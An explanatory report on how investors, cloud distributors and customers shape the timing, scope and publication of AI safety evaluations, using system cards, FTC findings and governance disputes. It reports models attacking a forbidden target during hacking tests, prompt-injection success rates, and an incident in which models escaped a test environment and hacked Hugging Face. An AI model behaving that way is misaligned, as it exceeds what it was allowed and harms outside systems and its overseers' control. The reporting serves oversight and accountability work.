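# How investors and commercial partners influence the timing, choice and publication of AI safety evaluations

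## Who pays for, sells and tests advanced AI models

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, or whether its safeguards work. The developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, run these tests before a release and often let outside organisations run others. No law requires developers to bring in outside testers, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, so the two sides largely negotiate the terms themselves.

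While a developer tests a new model, its investors, the cloud companies that plan to sell the model and the large customers that plan to build on it are waiting for the release. Outside testers also have a stake, because they need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model and the developer sometimes pays them. Any of these relationships could affect when a model is tested, which tests are chosen or what is published, though it is harder to establish how often they do.

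### What a test looks like

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses. The questions came from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements about it, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 55.78%, while 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI estimated that an expert at the 80th percentile would score 31%.

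That result does not show that a novice with Astra's help could produce a virus. OpenAI uses the test because it believes that laboratory troubleshooting is one of the main obstacles for a novice, and a model that outscores most experts may lower that obstacle. The score also depends on how evaluators count refusals. Astra refused to answer some questions, and its score rose to 63.11% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get a cautious upper figure. SecureBio ran its virology test on a pre-release version, excluded the refused questions, and reported 57.8%.

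The virology questions measure a capability, while other tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. A third kind of test measures safeguards. The security company Gray Swan hid hostile instructions in material the models had to read, and estimated that such an attack would succeed within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

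Researchers disagree about how far test results carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the setting in which it ran, though he thinks some findings are meaningful. OpenAI treats its capability scores as a lower bound, because better prompting or more time might reveal greater capability. Results depend heavily on the model version, the set-up and the scoring, so whoever controls those details can strongly influence the outcome.

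### From training to launch

During training, a developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them snapshots), at intervals. Developers also keep a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous question, testers cannot tell whether it could have answered. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it generally tests several snapshots and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Testing an early checkpoint leaves time to fix the problems testers find, but that checkpoint may differ from the released product. The final checkpoint is the version customers get, but it may be ready only days before launch.

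Internal testing, or first-party evaluation, comes first and continues up to release. OpenAI blocked wide internal use of Astra until the model had passed a set of behavioural tests. It then measured Astra against the danger levels in its own safety policy. A model is "High" in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. Astra's refusal-adjusted scores exceeded OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for that level, and the company treated the model as High. In cybersecurity, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the top level, "Critical". Part of the evidence was an exercise in which Astra attacked a widely used web browser while experts supervised but gave no hints. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

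Outside testing, or third-party evaluation, overlapped with this work:

- SecureBio tested biological knowledge, laboratory-related tasks and refusals, on versions with and without safeguards.
- Irregular, a security company, set Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.
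- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, examined whether people could still follow and monitor the model's reasoning. It ran out of time for the tests in which the model acts with tools, and it made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall.

The split between in-house and outside testing varies. Anthropic ran most of its Opus 5 evaluations in-house. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how OpenAI's practices fit Californian and European law, says only that the company "may" seek input from independent evaluators.

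At OpenAI, a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets the danger levels, the company's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and a safety committee of the board oversees the decision. The committee hears about the evaluations for a major release from the company's leadership. Commercial pressure is most likely to enter at the release decision, because the executives who make it are also responsible for revenue and partnerships.

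On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched Astra and published its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations. ChatGPT subscribers and buyers through Microsoft's Azure cloud service were to get access within days.

The company that sells a model also writes its system card and chooses what to include. In the safeguards section of Astra's card, OpenAI summarised a longer internal report and withheld details that might help attackers. It also kept revising the card after launch, and on 22 September it corrected scores on a health test that it had run with a faulty configuration. The level of detail also varies between tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared model reports with a reporting standard called STREAM.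 OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Companies may leave out detail because of haste, caution about hazardous information or a wish to look good, and readers cannot tell which from these counts.

### The parties

In this report, a commercial partner is a firm with money at stake in a developer's models. An investor supplies capital or computing power in return for a share of the developer's future value. A distributor sells another company's model or builds it into its own products. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure and uses them in its search engine, Bing. A large customer buys access for its staff or its own services and may get the model before the public does.

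One company often has several of these roles. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, sells its models and trains models of its own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies for testing and containing dangerous models, including Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A distributor on this list knows what a safety test involves and may also compete with the developer whose models it sells.

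NPR reports one estimate that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the third-party groups as mostly non-profits. METR and SecureBio are among the best known. METR measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own. Irregular and Gray Swan are commercial firms. UK AISI is a government body with no product to sell, but it too had limited time to test Astra.

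A non-profit evaluator can still depend on AI developers. Testing is developer-funded when the developer supports it with fees, grants or free computing. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR has acknowledged, in a disclosure quoted by NPR, that such benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

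METR marks twelve of the 15 evaluation reports in its catalogue as partnerships with a developer and three as having no company involvement. Those three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) that anyone can download and run. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator without a partnership can test it only after release, and with only the access a paying user has.

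Independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they test, which can create a conflict of interest, according to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two 2026 laws on AI evaluators, in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to internal systems, can have the same conflict. Anthropic's first such partner, the consulting firm Accenture, also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the access limits in OpenAI's arrangements.

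### Where influence can arise

Commercial partners can influence developers, and developers can influence the evaluators who test their models. An investor might make money conditional on a product milestone. A distributor might announce a date for its own product or share in the release decision, as Microsoft did through a joint safety board with OpenAI. The developer, in turn, grants evaluators access, may pay for the evaluation, sets the testing period and can insist on reading the report first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" in their dealings with evaluators.

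Pressure from a developer's commercial partners can also affect its evaluators. If a distributor insists on a launch date, the developer may give its evaluators less time, and they may never learn that the distributor's demand was the reason.

Either relationship can influence the timing, choice and publication of tests. Timing means when a test starts, how long it lasts and whether it ends before the launch. Choice means which dangers the testers look for, which checkpoint they receive and which organisation does the testing. Publication means what the public learns and when.

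A review right is a contract term that lets the developer read, and sometimes approve, an evaluator's report before publication. Redaction is the removal of a passage from that report. Redacting attack instructions to keep them secret serves a different purpose from redacting an embarrassing score, though the two can look the same to readers. Editorial control is the power to decide what the report says and whether it is published. Selective reporting means publishing some results and omitting others based on what they show.

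### Three grades of evidence

Claims about commercial influence rest on very different kinds of proof, and it helps to keep three grades apart.

A **documented act** is a recorded action by a partner, such as a message asking for an earlier launch, sworn testimony about a meeting, or a public statement. In the relation between developer and evaluator, it is a recorded action by the developer. A documented act proves only what the record covers, so a request for an earlier launch does not show that anyone cut a test short in response.

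A **contractual power** is a right that a party holds under an agreement, whether or not the party has used it. For example, METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of the post. This gave OpenAI the power to stop or change the text. The disclosure does not establish that OpenAI changed a finding. An unused power can still matter, because an evaluator who expects a veto may soften a sentence in advance, but showing that this happened would require separate evidence.

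An **inference from incentives** concludes that a party probably did something because it stood to gain from it. For example, one might infer that an investor probably pressed for an early launch because the investor would profit from one. Such reasoning helps investigators decide where to look, but it is weak proof, partly because the same party usually also has incentives to do the opposite.

According to NPR, SecureBio reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test Astra, but that it received four and cut the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. This is good evidence that the test was rushed and that the developer had power over the evaluator's timetable. It is not evidence that Microsoft, an investor or a customer wanted the test shortened,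 and SecureBio's disclosure, as NPR describes it, names no such party. Developers have their own reasons to hurry, such as rivals' upcoming releases, revenue from a new model and staff who want to finish. Attributing the haste to a partner would require further evidence, such as a request, a contractual deadline or a payment that depended on the date.

Partners can also want more testing. A distributor that builds a model into its own products will share the blame if the model helps a criminal or leaks a customer's data, and a bank that relies on the model must answer to regulators. These are inferences from incentives, no stronger than the inference that investors want speed, but there is also some public evidence. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, cites a post by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among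 companies' calls to place outside evaluators inside developers. Nvidia, which supplies developers with chips and has invested in some of them, signed a voluntary White House document in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Both acts support testing in general, but neither shows a partner asking a developer to hold back a particular model until the tests were done.

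## What investors can require of an AI developer, and the company rules that limit them

An investor who wants a developer to launch sooner or test for longer needs leverage, such as votes, a board seat, a payment it has yet to make, a supply of computing power, or a right to each new model. Most contracts that grant such leverage are confidential, and much of what the public knows about them comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, ordered five companies to supply information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic.

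The companies supplied information until September 2024. FTC staff anonymised or blacked out many passages to protect trade secrets, so the report often describes a contract term without naming the partnership it comes from. The staff were studying competition and did not set out to examine safety tests. Their account of the contracts is good evidence of the powers partners had, but it gives no example of a partner using one to shorten or lengthen a safety test.

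The staff also collected the sums that the press and the companies had made public by January 2025:

| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported commitment to spend on the partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The Amazon figure leaves out any spending Anthropic promised in return for Amazon's latest $4 billion. Anthropic had reportedly promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested.

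### Shares, votes and board seats

Shareholders gain when the developer becomes more valuable, but their shares give them power over a launch only if the shares come with votes or a board seat. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to press reports cited by FTC staff. The staff knew of no public disclosure of the kind of stake Microsoft held in OpenAI.

A director can ask for test results, question a release date and vote to replace the chief executive. An observer can attend board meetings but has no vote. Microsoft had an observer's seat at OpenAI until 2024, and Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards at once for more than three years. Even a director has less influence if the chief executive does not keep the board informed. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said she and her colleagues learned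 about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter.

A partner without a board seat may still have a right to advise the developer or to be told of its plans. At least one of the three partnerships let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. With notice, a partner could object to a postponed launch or ask for more tests before the decision was final. The FTC staff redacted the subject on which one partner had input, so readers cannot tell whether it included model releases. The staff say partners had used these rights to varying extents.

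### Revenue shares and conditional payments

Press reports indicate that all three partnerships gave the cloud company a share of revenue from the developer's models, in some cases including the developer's direct sales. Such a partner earns more when a new model attracts customers, so a late launch delays or reduces its income.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their arrangement in April 2026. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, but the total is now capped, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). The cap gives Microsoft less reason to want fast releases if OpenAI is likely to reach it well before 2030, because a late model would only postpone the payments. If OpenAI is unlikely to reach the cap, Microsoft permanently loses 20% of any revenue lost to a delay.

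Investors can also make a payment depend on an event, such as a corporate restructuring, a share listing or the developer's AI reaching a certain level of capability. A developer that needs the payment has a reason to make the event happen sooner. A capability condition would also give both the investor and the developer a financial interest in how evaluators interpret test results.

Under the earlier agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI was to pay Microsoft until it achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from showing that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft from disputing it. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that the 2026 terms removed this condition, and the payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The two companies therefore have one less commercial reason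 to argue over the results of capability tests.

Other large deals in 2026 tied an investment to a purchase or a stock market listing. Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Anthropic arranged to sell $26 billion of shares to business partners, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, alongside its listing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). These ties make the companies more dependent on each other, but do not in themselves give the investor a say over safety tests.

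### Cloud spending and the order of release

When a cloud company invests in a developer that has promised to buy its services, much of the money returns to the cloud company as payment for computing, which FTC staff call circular spending. The developer owes these payments whether or not its next model has launched, so it needs revenue to arrive on time.

A cloud company that invests in an AI developer may be better able than the developer to wait for a launch. One cloud company told the FTC that its risk was limited because it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. The developer would bear more of the cost of a delay, so it might hurry a launch even if the investor didn't ask it to.

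By November 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer. Of that, $70.7 billion fell due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the company's October prospectus that it had $131 billion on hand. A company in that position could probably afford to postpone a model by a few weeks, although a long delay would be harder.

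Exclusivity terms affect a launch more directly. One cloud company described its "core ask" as getting new models and updates at the same time as the developer's own customers. At least one partnership went further and barred the developer from releasing a new model independently before launching it on the partner's cloud. If the partner's engineers needed two more weeks, the developer would have to wait or negotiate, and waiting might give its testers two more weeks as well. But if the partner had already promised the model to its customers, the developer could come under pressure to hurry.

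Microsoft's current right is weaker. It sets the order of release but not the date. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* both say that OpenAI's products "will ship first on Azure", unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the capabilities they need. OpenAI may also sell all its products through other clouds.

A distributor's own research affects how urgently it needs its partner's next model. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI, given their investment in a developer. A distributor that relies on its partner has little to offer customers if the partner's model is late. Another cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. A company that already had a competitive model could wait longer for its partner's next one.

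### Access to information and technology

The partnerships gave cloud companies information that outsiders do not get. One cloud company saw the developer's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. Some cloud companies could also place their own engineers at the developer.

Several partnerships also gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, and some gave it the right to test or sell that technology. The FTC staff mention access to model specifications, development methods, and the processes for testing and deploying models. Such a partner could run its own safety tests and ask the developer to fix any problems it found. It could also see from the revenue data how much a delayed launch was costing.

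Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The licence stopped being exclusive in April 2026, so OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. A similar right made it easier for Microsoft to oppose OpenAI's board in November 2023.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

That month OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned after four days. According to Channel Futures, Microsoft had objected and OpenAI employees had written a letter to the board. Toner and two other directors who had moved against Altman, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, left the board.

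After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, New York magazine asked Microsoft's Satya Nadella what would happen if OpenAI disappeared. The FTC staff quote his answer that "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He added that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the data. The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's technology or offering its staff jobs, so it risked being left in control of a company that had lost many of its employees.

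Microsoft's part in the reversal is hard to separate from that of the employees. The employees might have forced the reversal alone, but Microsoft's wealth and readiness to hire them must have made their threat more credible. The documented facts are that a financier opposed a board's decision and that the decision did not last. The episode shows that a board's legal authority over its chief executive can be weak in practice when the company depends on one partner and its staff side with that partner.

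The dispute over Altman's removal from OpenAI is poor evidence about safety evaluations. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, cited a law firm's review that rejected the idea that a safety concern had made it necessary to replace him. Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice" against the profit motive. The two positions are compatible, because a board that cannot uphold its decision in a dispute over candour would probably also struggle to do so in a dispute over a profitable model.

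### Valuations and share listings

A stock market listing brings in new investors, who can sell their shares when growth disappoints. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*, reported that OpenAI's March funding round had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The company had not decided when to list, and said some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. By late October the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the listing in 2027.

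Anthropic moved faster towards a public listing. *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that a funding round in May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion, and that it published its prospectus on 26 October. According to Protos' *LIVE*, it went public in November at an expected price of $83 a share, which valued it at more than $1 trillion.

Investors were already reacting to Anthropic's growth. By Mowshowitz's account, revenue rose 45% over the third quarter, which he called slow for the company, and prediction markets then marked it down by about 4%. He attributed part of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were less competitive. Executives who expect such a reaction have a reason to release a better model quickly, even if no shareholder asks them to.

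A prospectus can also reveal safety problems, because it warns buyers about risks to the business. One heading in Anthropic's prospectus says its models "have in the past behaved" in unintended or misaligned ways, including by taking harmful actions nobody had directed. The heading names no model, test or score, so investors learn much less from it than they would from a system card. It also does not establish that securities law requires companies to publish their safety results. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the danger, and that Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He also noted that the prospectus ruled out a unilateral slowdown by Anthropic. The company would admit embedded evaluators on its own, but its other proposals for slowing down had to apply to the whole industry.

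### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Microsoft is one of the outside investors.

The Foundation's special Class N stock gives it the power to choose the corporation's board, which a quarter of the shares would not normally be enough to do. OpenAI described this arrangement in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities in the state. While the Foundation keeps the stock, its board alone appoints the corporation's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum uses the word "sole" only for the power to appoint, so it is unclear whether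 other shareholders can remove directors too.

The corporation needs the Foundation's written approval before it creates new shares that carry a vote on directors, except for some issues of Class B stock. OpenAI therefore cannot freely offer a new investor a vote on directors. The Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a material reduction in its Class N rights.

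The memorandum also requires the corporation's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, when deciding "safety and security issues". Directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", so they could not count Microsoft's lost revenue share as a reason against postponing a model for more tests.

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require further safeguards or halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also promised the committee a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, sits on the Foundation's board and can attend the corporation's board meetings but is not a director of the corporation.

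The committee has used its power to delay models. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had formally requested a delay twice. At other times, its requests for more information before a final review also held up a model. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of OpenAI, reported this testimony and acknowledged that it was encouraging. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee could postpone a launch, but not that an investor had wanted the model sooner.

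The same lawyers point to several weaknesses. OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security", nor published the contract that gives the committee its approval right. They found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and its members are part-time directors. As of early September 2026, the committee's chair was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. California required a second such director by late October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states the same condition as at least two such directors, including the chair.

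Some directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI. In July 2026 it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer, according to Not For Private Gain. Most of the corporation's directors must be independent, but the corporation's board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence. A customer may want a model quickly or may want a safer one, and it is unclear from the appointments which either man prefers.

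An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about how the rule works in practice. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these earlier failures.

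Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this incident. But the incident is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the rule than that the tests were unsafe. Staff may have continued because they misjudged the danger, and the account doesn't show directors weighing shareholders' profits.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The article names no investor who pressed for speed. The claims are still allegations, but the lawsuit may bring out internal records on why OpenAI kept testing.

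### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no non-profit parent. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove some of the company's directors through a special class of stock, Class T. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust's arrangements are meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in Anthropic.

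The Trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). These increases depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. New funding usually dilutes existing owners' control of a company, but here it could bring the trustees closer to a majority. Under the structure in Anthropic's November 2026 filing, the Trust elects most of the directors.

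Anthropic's investors also have few votes on other matters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on questions put to shareholders generally, through a Class F share. The business partners who bought $26 billion of stock alongside the listing received Class N shares, which carry no votes. OpenAI also has Class N stock, but its holders have the power to appoint the board.

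These rules protect the company from its investors but leave its founders with a great deal of power. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not a safety body.

The Trust's power also works more slowly than the power of OpenAI's committee. Anthropic's managers run the company day to day, and the trustees choose the directors who oversee them. If the trustees thought a model needed more tests, they could urge the directors to intervene or elect new directors. That threat might change a manager's mind, but it does not give the trustees a right to halt a launch. Anthropic's description sets out the trustees' powers but does not show them using those powers over a particular model.

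### When investors want more testing

Like distributors, investors can lose money from a hasty launch, and a shareholder who plans to keep the stock for years might accept a month's delay to avoid a costly accident. Investors could ask for more tests at the regular stakeholder meetings that OpenAI planned to hold after Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. A company spokesperson said the meetings were meant to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security".

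A distributor could also refuse to sell a model until it had seen better evaluation results. That could delay the whole release if the contract bars the developer from launching before the distributor's cloud has the model. Microsoft has probably had less of this power since April 2026, because OpenAI can now reach customers through other clouds.

The rules that protect developers from impatient investors also limit what cautious investors can demand. At Anthropic, outside shareholders who want more testing cannot outvote the founders. At OpenAI, an investor who feared a costly accident could not ask directors to consider the investor's losses, and would have to argue that the model threatened OpenAI's mission. If the model were dangerous, an investor would often request the same thing on either ground.

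Large customers can influence an AI developer without having votes in the company. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Protos. Any of them could ask for more test results before renewing a contract.

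## When a distributor shares the release decision

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint process for reviewing powerful models before either company released them. The following year Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India, reportedly without clearance from the companies' joint board. This is the best documented case of a commercial partner affecting the timing of a release, although the evidence for the details is uneven. Microsoft has admitted the central fact, witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI have testified under oath about related events, and the rest comes from journalists' reports.

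### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI both described their Deployment Safety Board in papers for the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023. Microsoft (2023) said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment", which would include building the model into a product such as Bing. OpenAI (2023) described a board that "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold".

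These descriptions differ on how much power the board had. If the board approves decisions, it can presumably also refuse them, which would let Microsoft and OpenAI hold up each other's launches. That is a much stronger power than an investor's right to advise the developer or receive advance notice. But Microsoft mentioned only review, not approval. Neither company's description gave the thresholds, named the members or explained what would happen if the two sides disagreed.

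Staff from both companies prepared files for each review, recording how they had looked for, measured and tried to reduce risks. The files covered adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and third-party evaluations "as appropriate". The board considered what the model could do and whether it behaved as its makers intended. It dealt only with deployment and had no role in deciding whether to train a model.

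Microsoft then did a separate safety review of its own product. A model can behave differently once a distributor adds filters, instructions and access to web search, so Microsoft tested the full product as well as the model. OpenAI had no stated role in this review.

According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was the first deployment that qualified for the board's review. Both companies confirmed that the review took place, but neither gave its date, so the public cannot tell whether it came before or after Microsoft first gave users access to GPT-4.

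Former OpenAI director Helen Toner testified that the methods of OpenAI's safety board, probably meaning the joint board, became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. This implies that the early reviews, of which GPT-4's was the first, were fairly rough.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The chatbot's code name was Sydney. In the summer of 2022 OpenAI gave Microsoft its next model, GPT-4, which Microsoft found much more capable than the one behind ChatGPT. Microsoft then already had an established way to try the unreleased model on the public.

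In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* on what followed, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarised their findings and Microsoft's response. On that account, the main claims stand as follows:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 | Admitted by Microsoft, after an earlier denial |
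| The users did not know they were using GPT-4 | Reported |
| The joint board had not cleared the test | Reported |
| OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test | Reported |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the test at a board meeting | Reported |
| Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of it informally after that meeting | Reported |

Microsoft's admission is the strongest of this evidence because it contradicts the company's spokesman Frank Shaw, who had told *The New York Times* that the India tests did not involve GPT-4. Microsoft was less direct in February 2023, when it told Futurism's *Beta Busted* that Sydney was an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing more than a year before. That may have been accurate about how the tests started, but it left out the newer model.

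It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against it, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if the leaders knew of a proposal but not that Microsoft had gone ahead. The summary also does not establish when Altman found out, so his silence at the board meeting could mean that he withheld the information or did not yet have it.

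Reporters had found signs of the test three years earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* described public testing of the chatbot in November 2022, with problems much like those that became famous after the launch. Fortune (2023) also reported that users in India had encountered the chatbot months before. Later reporting identified the model and added that the test had not been cleared. GPT-4 may not have caused the November complaints, since Microsoft had also been running older models under the same code name.

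The sworn evidence mostly concerns what OpenAI's directors were told. McCauley testified that she had worried whether Altman was open enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The article also lists the India deployment among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported McCauley's testimony that doubts were growing about whether the non-profit board really oversaw the business. The evidence supports the claim that safety information reached directors poorly, but it doesn't identify who at Microsoft authorised the test.

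The companies had agreed to review a model before its first downstream deployment, and putting GPT-4 into a public search engine fits that description well. Microsoft could argue that a small trial is a product test and not a release. It listed gradual release among its safety measures for Bing, because problems can then be found while few people are affected, and said that what it learned in India had informed its work on the new Bing. This argument would be stronger if the board had known of the trial and the users had known what they were testing.

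If the reports are right, Microsoft exposed the public to an OpenAI model before the agreed review and against OpenAI's advice. The model was the first to qualify for review by the board. Jacob Hilton, a researcher quoted in the investigation, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored". A board that approves releases can do little to stop a partner that already has the model, unless the partner faces consequences for going ahead without approval. None of this shows that Microsoft cancelled an evaluation or asked OpenAI to change a result.

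### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

A second dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, has testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Harrison Dupré calls the board "internal" and does not name the model, but lawyers' questions to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, in the same lawsuit link the dispute to GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board.

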